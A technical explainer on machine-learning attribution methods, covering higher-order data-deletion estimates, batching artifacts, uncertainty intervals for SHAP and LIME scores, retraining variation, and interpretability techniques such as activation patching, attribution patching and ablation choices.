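(12 − 9w) / (3 − w) = 4 − 1.67w − 0.56w² − 0.19w³ − …

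Setting w to 1 removes the sample completely. The first-order term alone gives −1.67, which is the influence function's prediction. Adding the second-order term gives −2.22, and adding the third gives −2.41, close to the true −2.5.

A model with n training samples has n² second-order terms and n³ third-order terms, far too many to store. Gunn therefore draws k random directions, each of which assigns a (complex) number to every training sample. For each direction, the software trains the model once while computing how the parameters would respond, to several orders, if the samples' weights changed in that direction. These results don't depend on the question, so the same stored data can later predict the loss on one text or the probability of another. To estimate the effect of deleting a set of samples D, the software combines the k directions:

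order-r effect ≈ C(n + r − 1, r) · average over i of qᵢᵣ · sᵢʳ

Here qᵢᵣ is the order-r response of the measured output in direction i, and sᵢ is the sum of the complex conjugates of that direction's numbers over the samples in D. The full algorithm replaces the plain average with a more robust one.

The guarantee depends on a stability assumption, which requires higher-order effects to shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues later adapted this assumption to prompts. With probability 1 − δ, the error for d deleted samples is at most ε · α(4√d), where α describes how stable the model is. Training, storage and prediction all grow by a factor of about log(1/δ)/ε², apart from smaller terms.

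That factor hides large constants. With the settings in Gunn's proof, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 require about 62,000 directions and as many training runs. Storing 62,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bytes per parameter would take 1.7 petabytes, before counting the higher-order terms. Fewer directions may be enough in practice, but then the guarantee is weaker.

Gunn's experiment used 500 directions and microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate names. Gunn predicted how deleting all 18 names that contain an "x" would change the loss on the name "max", then compared the prediction with the true loss. Adding second- and third-order terms made the prediction more accurate than the linear one, and the higher-order terms shrank as the assumption requires. But Gunn didn't measure how α changes with the size of the model or the dataset. The result proves that accurate predictions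 are possible for stable models, but leaves open whether large language models are stable enough.

### When the output depends on other rows

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, can leave out a training sample without retraining. They read a table of labelled training rows together with a new row and predict the new row's label in a single forward pass, so deleting a training row from this context has the same effect as training without it. With 1,000 rows in the context, 1,001 forward passes give exact leave-one-out scores, with no Hessian or checkpoints. The scores cover only the rows in the context, not the data used to pretrain the model.

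Removing features works in a similar way. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (2024) uses this to compute Shapley values without approximating the retraining that each set of features would otherwise need. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version that marks the absent features as missing and keeps the full dataset as context. Another version fills the context with up to 50,000 training rows in which different sets of features are missing. With 10 features there are 1,022 such sets, so each gets only about 49 rows.

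Prediction is slow when the context is large. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that every prediction processes the whole context and that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows. With ten times as many training rows, each pass therefore takes about a hundred times as much computation in the attention layers, and leave-one-out scores need ten times as many passes.

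Row order can also matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that none of the models it examined guarantees the same prediction after rows or columns are reordered or classes are renamed, although they have largely learned to ignore such changes. A very small leave-one-out score may therefore reflect the rearrangement of the table rather than the missing row.

Attribution software usually assumes that each row's output depends only on that row, so it can save time by putting many altered copies of a sample into one batch. For Integrated Gradients, Captum copies the input once for each step. For methods that remove features, it has a setting for how many altered copies go into each model call, and this setting can change the scores if the rows affect one another.

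Suppose a model adds up an applicant's two features and subtracts the average total of everyone in the batch. An applicant with features 4 and 2 is alone in the batch, so the output is 0. We replace each feature with 0 in turn:

| How the software runs the model | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One altered copy per call | 0 | 0 |
| Both altered copies in one call | 1 | −1 |
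| One altered copy with two fixed applicants (totals 3 and 6) | 2.67 | 1.33 |

In the second row, the altered copies have totals of 2 and 4, and the model compares them with each other, so the scores are an artifact of how the copies were batched. The scores in the last row are meaningful because they measure how the features affect the applicant's standing among particular competitors.

When Captum packs several copies into one call, it checks that the number of outputs grows in proportion to the batch. This catches a model that returns one number for the whole batch, but the model above returns one output per row and passes. Networks with batch normalisation have the same problem if left in training mode, because they then use the batch's own averages. So do models that rank a list of items against one another.

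A safer approach is to wrap the model in a function that takes one row, inserts it into a fixed set of other rows and returns a single output. The software should then run one altered copy per call, which is slower. Some tabular models don't need this precaution for new rows. In *TabFM* (2026), the prediction for each new row depends only on that row and the labelled training rows, so splitting or reordering the new rows doesn't change the predictions. The altered copies can share a batch as long as the training rows stay fixed.

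Even then, users have to decide which rows to alter. Shuffling income only among the new rows measures how much the model relies on the link between income and repayment that it found in the training rows. Shuffling income among the training rows as well removes that link, and the model can use other columns instead. If debt carries almost the same information as income, the first test may give income a high importance and the second an importance near zero.

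## Which methods say how uncertain their scores are?

Most attribution software returns a bare list of numbers. If an applicant's debt gets a score of −3,000 euros, the applicant can't tell whether another run would have given −2,900 or −500. Four things can change the score:

| Source of uncertainty | What varies | Do more passes reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | The orders, sets or altered copies that the method happens to draw | Yes |
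| The user's settings | The baseline, the background data or the size of the neighbourhood | No |
| Noise in the input | The input itself, for example through measurement error | No |
| Retraining variation | The model, after training with another seed or data split | No |

More passes can measure the variation from the last three sources more precisely, but can't reduce it. The standard software for LIME and SHAP reports none of the four by default. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that most Shapley estimators return single numbers. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and TreeSHAP use no random draws, so repeated runs give identical scores. This can make the scores look more certain than they are, because the other three sources remain.

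### How many draws a given precision takes

Suppose we estimate a Shapley value from random orders, and the feature's contribution varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders. With 100 orders it is

0.2 / √100 = 0.02

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so here it is the score plus or minus 0.04. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.01 takes

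(1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,540 orders

For an image with 196 patches, that is about 300,000 forward passes instead of 19,500. The interval needs no extra passes, because the software can compute the standard deviation from contributions it has already recorded.

The calculation assumes that the orders drawn so far show how much a feature's contribution varies, which can fail when the feature matters in only a few orders. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all of its 100 features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature contributes 1 if it comes last and 0 if it doesn't, so its Shapley value is 0.01. In 100 random orders, a given feature has a 37% chance of never coming last. Its estimated score and standard error are then both 0, so the interval has no width and misses the true value.

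### Standard errors from paired draws

KernelSHAP gets its scores from a regression, so its standard errors need another formula. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that its errors approach a normal distribution as the number of draws n grows, with the covariance matrix

(1/n) · A⁻¹BA⁻¹

The matrix A depends only on how the method draws sets of features. The matrix B also depends on the squared gaps between the outputs v(S) and the best linear fit, so strong interactions make the scores less precise. A user can estimate both from the draws already made. In a test with four features, the formula matched the actual variation over 1,000 repeated runs with as few as 256 draws.

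Pairing each set with its complement never increases this variance for a given number of draws. But each paired draw needs two evaluations of v, so pairing has to at least halve the variance to match unpaired sampling with the same number of evaluations, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it does.

When features interact only in pairs, pairing removes the error completely. With random orders, one order and its reverse are enough. The joint effect of two features goes to whichever comes second, and the reverse order gives it to the other, so the average splits it evenly, as the exact Shapley value does. If two orders, each averaged with its reverse, give different scores, some interaction must therefore involve at least three features. With pairing, KernelSHAP is also exact for pairwise interactions once it has drawn enough different sets to determine its coefficients.

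For other models, the better estimator depends on whether one counts draws or model evaluations. In an example with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found smaller standard errors for paired orders than for paired KernelSHAP with the same number of draws. But an order and its reverse take 20 evaluations, while a pair of sets takes two, so KernelSHAP was more precise per evaluation.

Random orders have a different advantage when the model is a sum of parts that share no features, because every order gives each part the correct total. In an example with five features, two formed a separate part with only a pairwise interaction. One order and its reverse gave the first feature its exact score of −0.815, while KernelSHAP with 100 paired draws gave −0.859.

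### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built intervals into LIME and KernelSHAP. Their versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat the output for an altered copy z of the input as a linear function plus an error:

f(z) = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + ε, where ε ~ Normal(0, σ²/π(z))

Here π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives to the copy, so the model allows larger errors for copies with less weight. Before any runs, the method assumes that the scores φ follow a normal distribution around zero and assumes very little about σ². Combining these assumptions with the outputs gives a probability distribution for each score, centred on the usual LIME or KernelSHAP score. The 95% credible interval contains the score with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. A formula gives the distribution directly, so the intervals need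 no extra passes.

The error ε measures how badly the linear function fits, and more draws don't remove it. In the two-feature game, the intervals shrink towards the best fit's coefficients of 4 and 6 as draws are added, but the fit is still off by 1 on every set. A narrow interval therefore shows that more draws would barely change the coefficients, but the linear function may still fit the model badly.

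The same formulas can set the number of draws. The user chooses a precision W, and the method makes a small number S of draws to see how noisy the fit is. For a 95% interval, it then needs this many more:

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/1.96)²) − S

Here s² is the weighted average squared error of the fit, and π̄ is the average weight of the copies. With S = 200, s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the total is 768 draws, of which 568 remain. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width. A user who wants the full width to be 0.02 needs four times as many draws in total.

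On images of the digit 4, the estimated number of draws needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the lowest level of certainty and from 200 to 20,000 at higher levels. A fixed default such as 1,000 is more than some images need and far too few for others. The method can also reduce the number of passes by choosing copies for which the current fit's prediction is least certain. With copies chosen this way, the fit for photographs of French bulldogs stabilised within a few hundred passes, while random draws took more than 1,000.

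Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 draws and counting how often they contained the scores from 10,000 draws, which would ideally be 95% of the time.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, four labels | 91.4% to 94.8% | 89.2% to 94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 to 7 | 95.2% to 97.2% | 90.1% to 98.4% |

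"Reliable Post hoc Explanations: Modeling Uncertainty in Explainability" describes both BayesLIME and BayesSHAP as well calibrated. That is fair for BayesLIME, but on COMPAS the BayesSHAP intervals missed 12.1% of the time, more than twice the intended rate. The test also treats the best linear fit as the truth, so it can't show whether the linear function is a good explanation.

### Testing the ranking

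Many users look only at which features rank highest. Suppose two features have scores of 0.50 and 0.46, each with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028, so the difference of 0.04 is only 1.41 standard errors.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides a test for such cases. If the true scores are equal, a gap of at least 1.41 standard errors in one chosen direction has a probability of 7.9%. The test doubles this to 15.7% because the same data determined which feature ranked higher, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level. With four times as many draws, the same gap in scores would have a p-value of 0.5%.

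To check a longer ranking, the test compares the top feature with all lower ones, then does the same for the second feature, and so on until a comparison fails. The ranks above that point are all correct with probability at least 95%. An older approach compares every pair of features and corrects for the number of comparisons, which is 190 for 20 features, so it often misses real differences. The new test assumes that the scores are independent. KernelSHAP's scores are slightly correlated because they come from the same draws, but in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments the test remained valid and was somewhat conservative.

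Checking the ranking repeatedly and drawing more samples until it becomes significant makes a false result more likely. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore offer two procedures for drawing samples until the top features are clear. One uses a sequential test that remains valid however often the user checks, and the other calculates how many more samples the close pairs need. Neither can separate features whose true scores are equal, such as the job and the guarantor at a bank that requires both.

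### Do the intervals have the coverage they claim?

A global score depends on the random selection of rows in the dataset as well as the method's own random draws, so its interval has to account for both. SAGE, which computes Shapley values for a model's accuracy, came with intervals based on the random feature orders it draws. According to Gnasso, the developers of the xplainfi software package decline to offer these intervals for statistical conclusions because nobody has established their coverage, which is how often they contain the true value.

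Gnasso provides intervals for a variant of SAGE that fills in absent features using the conditional rule. The variant squares the gap between the prediction f(x) and v(S), the expected prediction given only the features in S. Squaring creates a bias when v(S) is estimated. If f(x) and the true v(S) are both 10, the true gap is 0. But if v(S) is estimated from 20 draws with a variance of 1, the estimate has a variance of 1/20, so the squared gap averages 0.05. To remove this bias, the method splits the draws into two halves, computes a gap from each and multiplies the two gaps. Their errors are independent, so the product is correct on average.

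In 100 repetitions with 500 rows each, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With so few repetitions, a true rate of 95% can come out as 91% by chance. The test was easy because it used a linear model and five independent, normally distributed features. The conditional and marginal rules give the same result when features are independent, so the test provides little evidence about coverage for correlated features, which the method was designed to handle. The intervals also leave out variation from retraining because they are computed for a fixed model.

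*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval using errors on held-out data. It proves a coverage guarantee for the Shapley values of whole modalities, such as all of a patient's images or all of the text, but not for individual pixels or words.

### Variation from the user's settings

A user can check the effect of a setting by changing it, rerunning the method, and comparing the change in scores with the variation between runs at the same setting. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* made this comparison for 120 samples, sorting numerical features into bins. With three bins, SHAP scores shifted by a median of about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than they did between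 runs at the same setting, so a user comparing two single runs couldn't have detected an effect. The top of the ranking never changed for either method.

The range of scores across settings is not a confidence interval. In the earlier example f = x₁ · x₂, Integrated Gradients gave x₁ an exact score of 1/2 with one baseline and 0 with another. Their average, 1/4, is not the right score for either baseline, and no probability distribution over baselines would make the range from 0 to 1/2 a 95% interval. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting scores with such choices, including the path, the way of altering inputs and the rule for passing relevance through a network.

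### VarGrad and VOICE

VarGrad uses the same noisy copies of the input as SmoothGrad, but returns the variance of the gradients instead of their average:

VarGradᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ (gᵢₖ − ḡᵢ)²

Here gᵢₖ is the gradient for feature i at copy k, and ḡᵢ is its average over all n copies. This variance measures how much the gradient differs between copies, and is easily mistaken for the uncertainty of the score. In the saturation example, where 2.3% of the noisy copies had a gradient of 1 and the rest 0, the gradients have a standard deviation of 0.149, however many copies we use. The uncertainty of the SmoothGrad score is its standard error, 0.149/√n, which is 0.021 for 50 copies and 0.002 for 5,000.

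With 5,000 copies, a 95% interval for the SmoothGrad score would be about 0.023 plus or minus 0.004. This interval is valid for the average gradient near x, but not for the feature's contribution, which is 1.

VarGrad mostly reflects how sharply the function bends near the input. For f = 3x, every noisy copy of the input has a gradient of 3, so VarGrad is 0 even though the feature matters. For f = x², VarGrad is four times the variance of the noise, so doubling the noise level quadruples it. The spread reflects real uncertainty only if the noise matches a real error in the input, not if the noise level was chosen because it gives a clean picture. For example, if a bank knows an applicant's income only to within 1,000 euros, it can vary the income by that much and report how the scores change.

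VOICE compares explanations for different labels instead of noisy copies. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, describe three steps:

1. Run the image through the network to get the predicted label P.
2. For every label Q with a probability above 0.00001, run a gradient-based method such as Grad-CAM on a loss that compares P with Q. Each resulting map highlights what separates P from Q.
3. Compute the variance of these maps at each pixel and rescale it to make a single map.

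The variance in VOICE's map comes from changing Q, the label we compare with P, not from random draws or repeated measurements. A bright pixel is one whose role depends on the choice of Q. Running VOICE again gives the same map, and the rescaling removes the units that an interval would need.

VOICE may be more useful as a warning of wrong predictions. On 500 ImageNet photographs, its map overlapped more with the explanation when the network was wrong. For Grad-CAM on the network VGG-16, the average overlap was 0.52 for wrong predictions and 0.39 for correct ones. This pattern held for all four explanation methods on all five convolutional networks. On a Swin transformer, the overlap for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was 14% lower for wrong predictions, but it was higher for wrong predictions when Prabhushankar and AlRegib counted only brighter pixels. They justify this threshold by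 noting that enlarging a 7 by 7 grid creates false overlaps. Because the direction of the difference can depend on the brightness threshold, the warning needs testing on new images before anyone relies on it.

### Retraining variation

A bank that retrains its loan model on nearly the same data may find that the new model is just as accurate but gives different attribution scores. Suppose the score for debt is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.02 from random draws, and five retrained models give 0.50, 0.31, 0.62, 0.44 and 0.58. The standard deviation between models is 0.12, and the random draws account for less than 3% of the variance. Using more draws would therefore barely reduce the disagreement between models.

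In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured this on 13 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 100 times. After each split, they retrained the models and ranked the features with 13 methods, including permutation importance, LRP, Shapley values and the built-in importance scores of simpler models. For methods that explain one output at a time, they added up the scores over the training samples.

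Their main measure, average overlap, compares the ten highest-ranked features in two lists. It calculates the share of features that the lists have in common in their top one, top two, and so on up to the top ten, then averages these shares. For example, the three-feature lists A, B, C and B, A, C have shares of 0, 1 and 1, so their average overlap is 0.67.

Stability was often low and varied widely:

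- On the DNase data, which has more features than samples, permutation importance with a random forest had an overlap above 0.9. Every other method was below 0.3.
- Logistic ridge regression, a simple linear model, had an overlap of 0.81 on a dataset of tumour genes but 0.22 on DNase.
- Random forests and permutation importance with random forests were the most stable on average, while Shapley values and methods for neural networks were the least stable.

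Gan and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and stability for any method, and found one on only four of the 26 datasets. Models with similar predictions could also rank features differently. For example, two linear classifiers had an agreement score of 0.92 for their predictions but an overlap of only 0.34 for their top features.

The overlap values are hard to compare across datasets because chance agreement depends on how many features there are. Two random rankings have an expected overlap of 5.5 divided by the number of features, which is 0.42 for the wine data, with 13 features, and almost zero for a dataset with thousands. An overlap of 0.9 on the wine data is therefore less impressive than 0.9 on DNase. High stability also doesn't show that a ranking is correct, since a method can make the same mistake every time.

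New splits change several things at once, including the training data and the samples to explain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) kept some of these fixed. When each model had its own test set, 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order. With 50 models that shared the same training and test data and differed only in their random seeds, 23% were still unstable, so randomness in training alone can change the ranking.

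*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) further trained 200 copies of a transformer with the same settings to isolate the effect of the seed in text models. It kept the models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and the texts that all of these models labeled the same way, then explained the predictions with LRP. LRP is deterministic, so any difference between the scores for a text must come from the models.

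Using more test samples doesn't reduce retraining variation either. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) compared attribution methods on models that estimate where a person is looking. In one comparison, resampling the test images gave an interval of ±0.10 degrees, while using five retrained models gave ±0.58 degrees. In another, resampling the images with only three trained models suggested a real difference between the methods, but the difference disappeared after more training runs. A paper that tests one trained model on thousands of images can therefore report a narrow interval for a result that would reverse if the model were retrained with another seed.

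Retraining large models many times is often impractical. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals for the SHAP scores of tree models and compares them with the variation between models retrained on resampled data. This comparison is a sensible check for any method that tries to predict this variation without retraining.

Whether this variation counts as error depends on the question. A rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's current model rejected her, so the scores of models the bank never used don't matter. A scientist who uses a model to find genes linked to a disease wants to learn about the disease, and if the top gene changes with the seed, its score reflects one training run more than it reflects biology.

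### Explaining a model's own uncertainty

Uncertainty attribution methods show how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a model's prediction, which is different from showing how uncertain the attribution scores themselves are. If a loan model outputs 20,000 euros, give or take 3,000, an uncertainty attribution divides responsibility for the 3,000 among the features.

A method from a 2025 paper by Florian Bley and colleagues uses an ensemble, a group of models that each make a prediction. It explains each model's prediction separately, then uses the variance of a feature's scores across the models as that feature's uncertainty attribution. The table shows two ensembles of two models each, with scores in thousands of euros.

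| Ensemble | Score for savings | Score for income | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, model A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| First, model B | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Second, model A | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Second, model B | 7 | 1 | 8 |

In the first ensemble, the savings scores have a variance of 1, which equals the variance of the output, so savings explain all of the disagreement. In the second, each feature's scores also have a variance of 1, but all the models give the same output. The covariance between the two features' scores is −1, so the variance of the output is 1 + 1 + 2(−1) = 0. A method that reports only the variances of the scores therefore attributes uncertainty to a prediction on which the models agree.

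*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating uncertainty attributions. It explains that Bley's approach needs a method whose scores add up to the prediction and respond linearly to it. LRP and Integrated Gradients qualify, but LIME and sampling-based versions of SHAP don't, because the noise from sampling gets mixed up with the model's uncertainty.

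The framework has eight measures for five properties: whether the attributions match the model's uncertainty, stay the same in repeated runs, change smoothly with the input, concentrate on few features, and respond when someone makes a feature more uncertain. Schiller and colleagues call the last property conveyance. They tested it by setting one feature to an extreme value and checking whether it rose in the ranking. The table gives some results for a network that predicts wine quality from 11 features. They created the ensemble by switching off random units of one network in each pass.

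| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | SHAP with random draws | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Repeatability, cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.976 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Rise in rank of the altered feature (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
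| Change after small input changes (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |

SHAP's repeatability is almost perfect when measured by cosine similarity but almost zero when measured by ranking. Its complexity is close to 2.398, the maximum for 11 features, which would mean that all the scores were equal. Apparently the noise from the draws gives every feature about the same variance. Two lists of nearly equal scores have a high cosine similarity, but their rankings are random. Nearly equal scores would also explain why SHAP does best in the last row, since they change little when the input changes.

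The measures also have problems. On handwritten digits, the altered pixels fell in the ranking for every method, which may be the fault of the test rather than the methods. The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Schiller and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures. They also note that their experiments covered only two simple datasets.

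Another approach explains the model's uncertainty. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) computes Shapley values for the width of a conformal prediction interval, so the scores show which features make the interval wider or narrower. The exact version trains a separate model for every subset of features, or 1,024 models for ten features. The paper therefore also offers an estimate from random draws, which is itself uncertain.

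## Do methods that study internal activations support the same operations?

An attribution can show that a language model used the word "Colosseum" to arrive at "Rome", but not which part of the network recalled the fact. Another group of methods scores the model's components instead of its input features. A component can be an attention head, a single neuron, or an MLP block (a block of neurons between attention layers). A component's activation is the number or vector it outputs during a run. These methods involve the same kinds of choices as feature attribution, about passes, comparison values, samples and uncertainty.

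### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
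3. Record how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every component.

The second prompt is the baseline. Components that do the same thing for both prompts, such as recognising English, score about zero even if the answer depends on them. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead find the components that track the language. The user therefore needs two prompts that differ only in the property of interest, which are easy to write for facts about landmarks but hard to write for a task like judging an essay.

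The direction of copying also matters. Suppose a model approves a loan only if one component detects a job and another detects a guarantor. Copying either component's activation from the run of a rejected applicant who has neither into an approved applicant's run changes the decision to a rejection, so this direction finds both components. Copying only one activation from the approved run into the rejected run changes nothing, because the model still doesn't detect the second requirement. If the model requires only one of the two, only this second direction finds the components. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising, which tests whether a component is necessary, and the second denoising, which tests whether it is sufficient.

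Real models also have redundant parts, such as backup attention heads that take over when another head fails. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so patching showed only the remaining 30%.

Activation patching takes one more forward pass for each component tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the language model Chinchilla 70B reads a prompt of 1,024 word pieces. Patching them all at ten passes per second would take more than eight years.

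### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let M be the output that we measure, a the component's activation on the first prompt, and δ the difference between its activations on the two prompts. A Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H holds the second derivatives of M. The left side is the effect that activation patching measures. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. One forward pass on each prompt gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. This is like gradient times input, with activations in place of features and the second prompt as the baseline.

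The estimate also has the saturation problem. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for some score s. On the first prompt s is 5, so the weight is 0.993 and the curve is almost flat. Patching lowers s to −1.

| Estimate | Change in the attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.724 |
| Gradient at the first prompt | −0.040 |
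| The same with the second-order term | −0.158 |
| Gradient halfway between the two | −0.630 |

Attribution patching would underestimate this effect by a factor of 18. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which helps most when δ is small but still misses most of the effect here. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that estimates using gradients from the midpoint came close to the measured effect at the position where the model reads out its answer. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly for each patch and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two more forward passes.

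Their second kind of failure is cancellation. A component might raise the output directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the linear estimate overstates the second effect by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. The remedy is to run one extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

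*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which the paper concludes that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. Random errors in the estimates could also explain this slope, without any general exaggeration. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which would also be the slope if the estimated and exact effects had equal spread.

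The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the test error to four components. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to rank the components and then patching the top ones exactly. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch important components that were ranked too low. To limit such misses, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an effect could still be hidden among them. Few methods for internal components offer even this much information about uncertainty.

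### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LTP, a method that removes the need for a second prompt. LTP starts with the vector that the model's last layer uses to score the target word and carries it backwards through the network. At each layer, it holds quantities such as the attention weights at their values from the forward pass, which makes the layer approximately linear. A component's score is the product of its output and the vector that arrives there. By default, half of the credit in an attention layer goes through the values and half through the queries and keys, much as in AttnLRP.

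LTP takes one forward and one backward pass, however many components the user scores. The table gives the total time and peak memory for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Known 1000, a dataset of short factual statements, and SQuAD, a dataset of questions about longer passages. DePass, the third method, splits the model's internal values into contributions and carries each one forward.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD |
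|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 14.9 s, 21.0 GB | 5,371 s, 15.6 GB |
| DePass | 14.9 s, 20.7 GB | 5,452 s, 17.2 GB |
| LTP | 5.0 s, 21.6 GB | 129 s, 17.5 GB |

LTP ran about 42 times as fast as activation patching on the long passages. The table omits attribution patching, which takes only one more forward pass than LTP, so LTP is probably only slightly faster than that method. LTP's main advantage over attribution patching is that it needs only one prompt.

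Jantsch and colleagues also checked LTP against exact patching on the indirect-object task, in which a model reads that Mary and John went to the shop and that Mary gave the apple to someone, and should complete the sentence with "John". Across 1,024 attention heads, the two methods' scores correlated at 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was close to random.

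Other results are mixed. In a test that removes or keeps the highest-ranked components, LTP scored 123.5 on factual statements, compared with 81.4 for attribution patching. On the indirect-object task, it scored 86.9, slightly above attribution patching (84.4) but below simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations (92.9). LTP also explains only the target word's score, so it misses components that help by lowering the scores of competing words. Its scores don't satisfy completeness either.

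### What replaces a removed activation

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a matched prompt. In many experiments, researchers instead remove a component, which is called ablation. They then have to choose what value counts as "removed", just as they have to choose a baseline for inputs.

Replacing a component's output with zero can exaggerate the component's importance, because it deletes information and also gives later layers a value they have never received. Suppose a component outputs 10 for half of the samples and 12 for the rest, and the next layer subtracts 11, so the result is −1 or 1. Replacing the component's output with zero makes the result −11, and the average squared error is 122. The error is only 1 if the output is replaced with its mean, 11, and 2 if it is replaced with the output from a randomly chosen sample.

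Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this false signal spoofing. To reduce it, they search for the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the model's output with a in place and its normal output

In the example, a* is the mean, but the two can differ in a non-linear network. Finding a* requires a separate run of gradient descent, starting from the mean. Li and Janson compared the replacements for the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. The second column gives the rank correlation between each replacement's effects and those of using a matched prompt, which they consider the best of the earlier measures. The third gives the effect with a* as a percentage of the effect with each replacement, for the median component.

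| Replacement | Agreement with matched prompt | Relative effect with a* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Activation from another sample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Activation from a matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zeros caused about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant. No fixed value can do less damage than a*, so the low percentages don't prove that a* gives the right answer. The agreement with matched prompts is better evidence. The optimal constant can also hide a component's role if most samples have the same answer, because a* may then encode that answer.

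The choice of ablation method has changed researchers' conclusions about circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. With everything outside the circuit set to its mean activation, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other reasonable settings and got results above 100% and below 0%. The score rose when connections were ablated instead of whole components, and fell when activations from other samples were used instead of means.

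In a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, whether a connection is judged essential depends on what replaces its activation. The model computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Replacing that activation with zeros destroys the information, so the connection is essential. Replacing it with an activation from another sample leaves the information intact, because positions are the same in every sample, and the connection then seems irrelevant. An earlier study had tested three circuit-finding algorithms against the circuit that is essential under replacement with zeros, although the algorithms themselves used activations from other samples, and all three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues tested them against the circuit for activations from other samples, all three found it perfectly.

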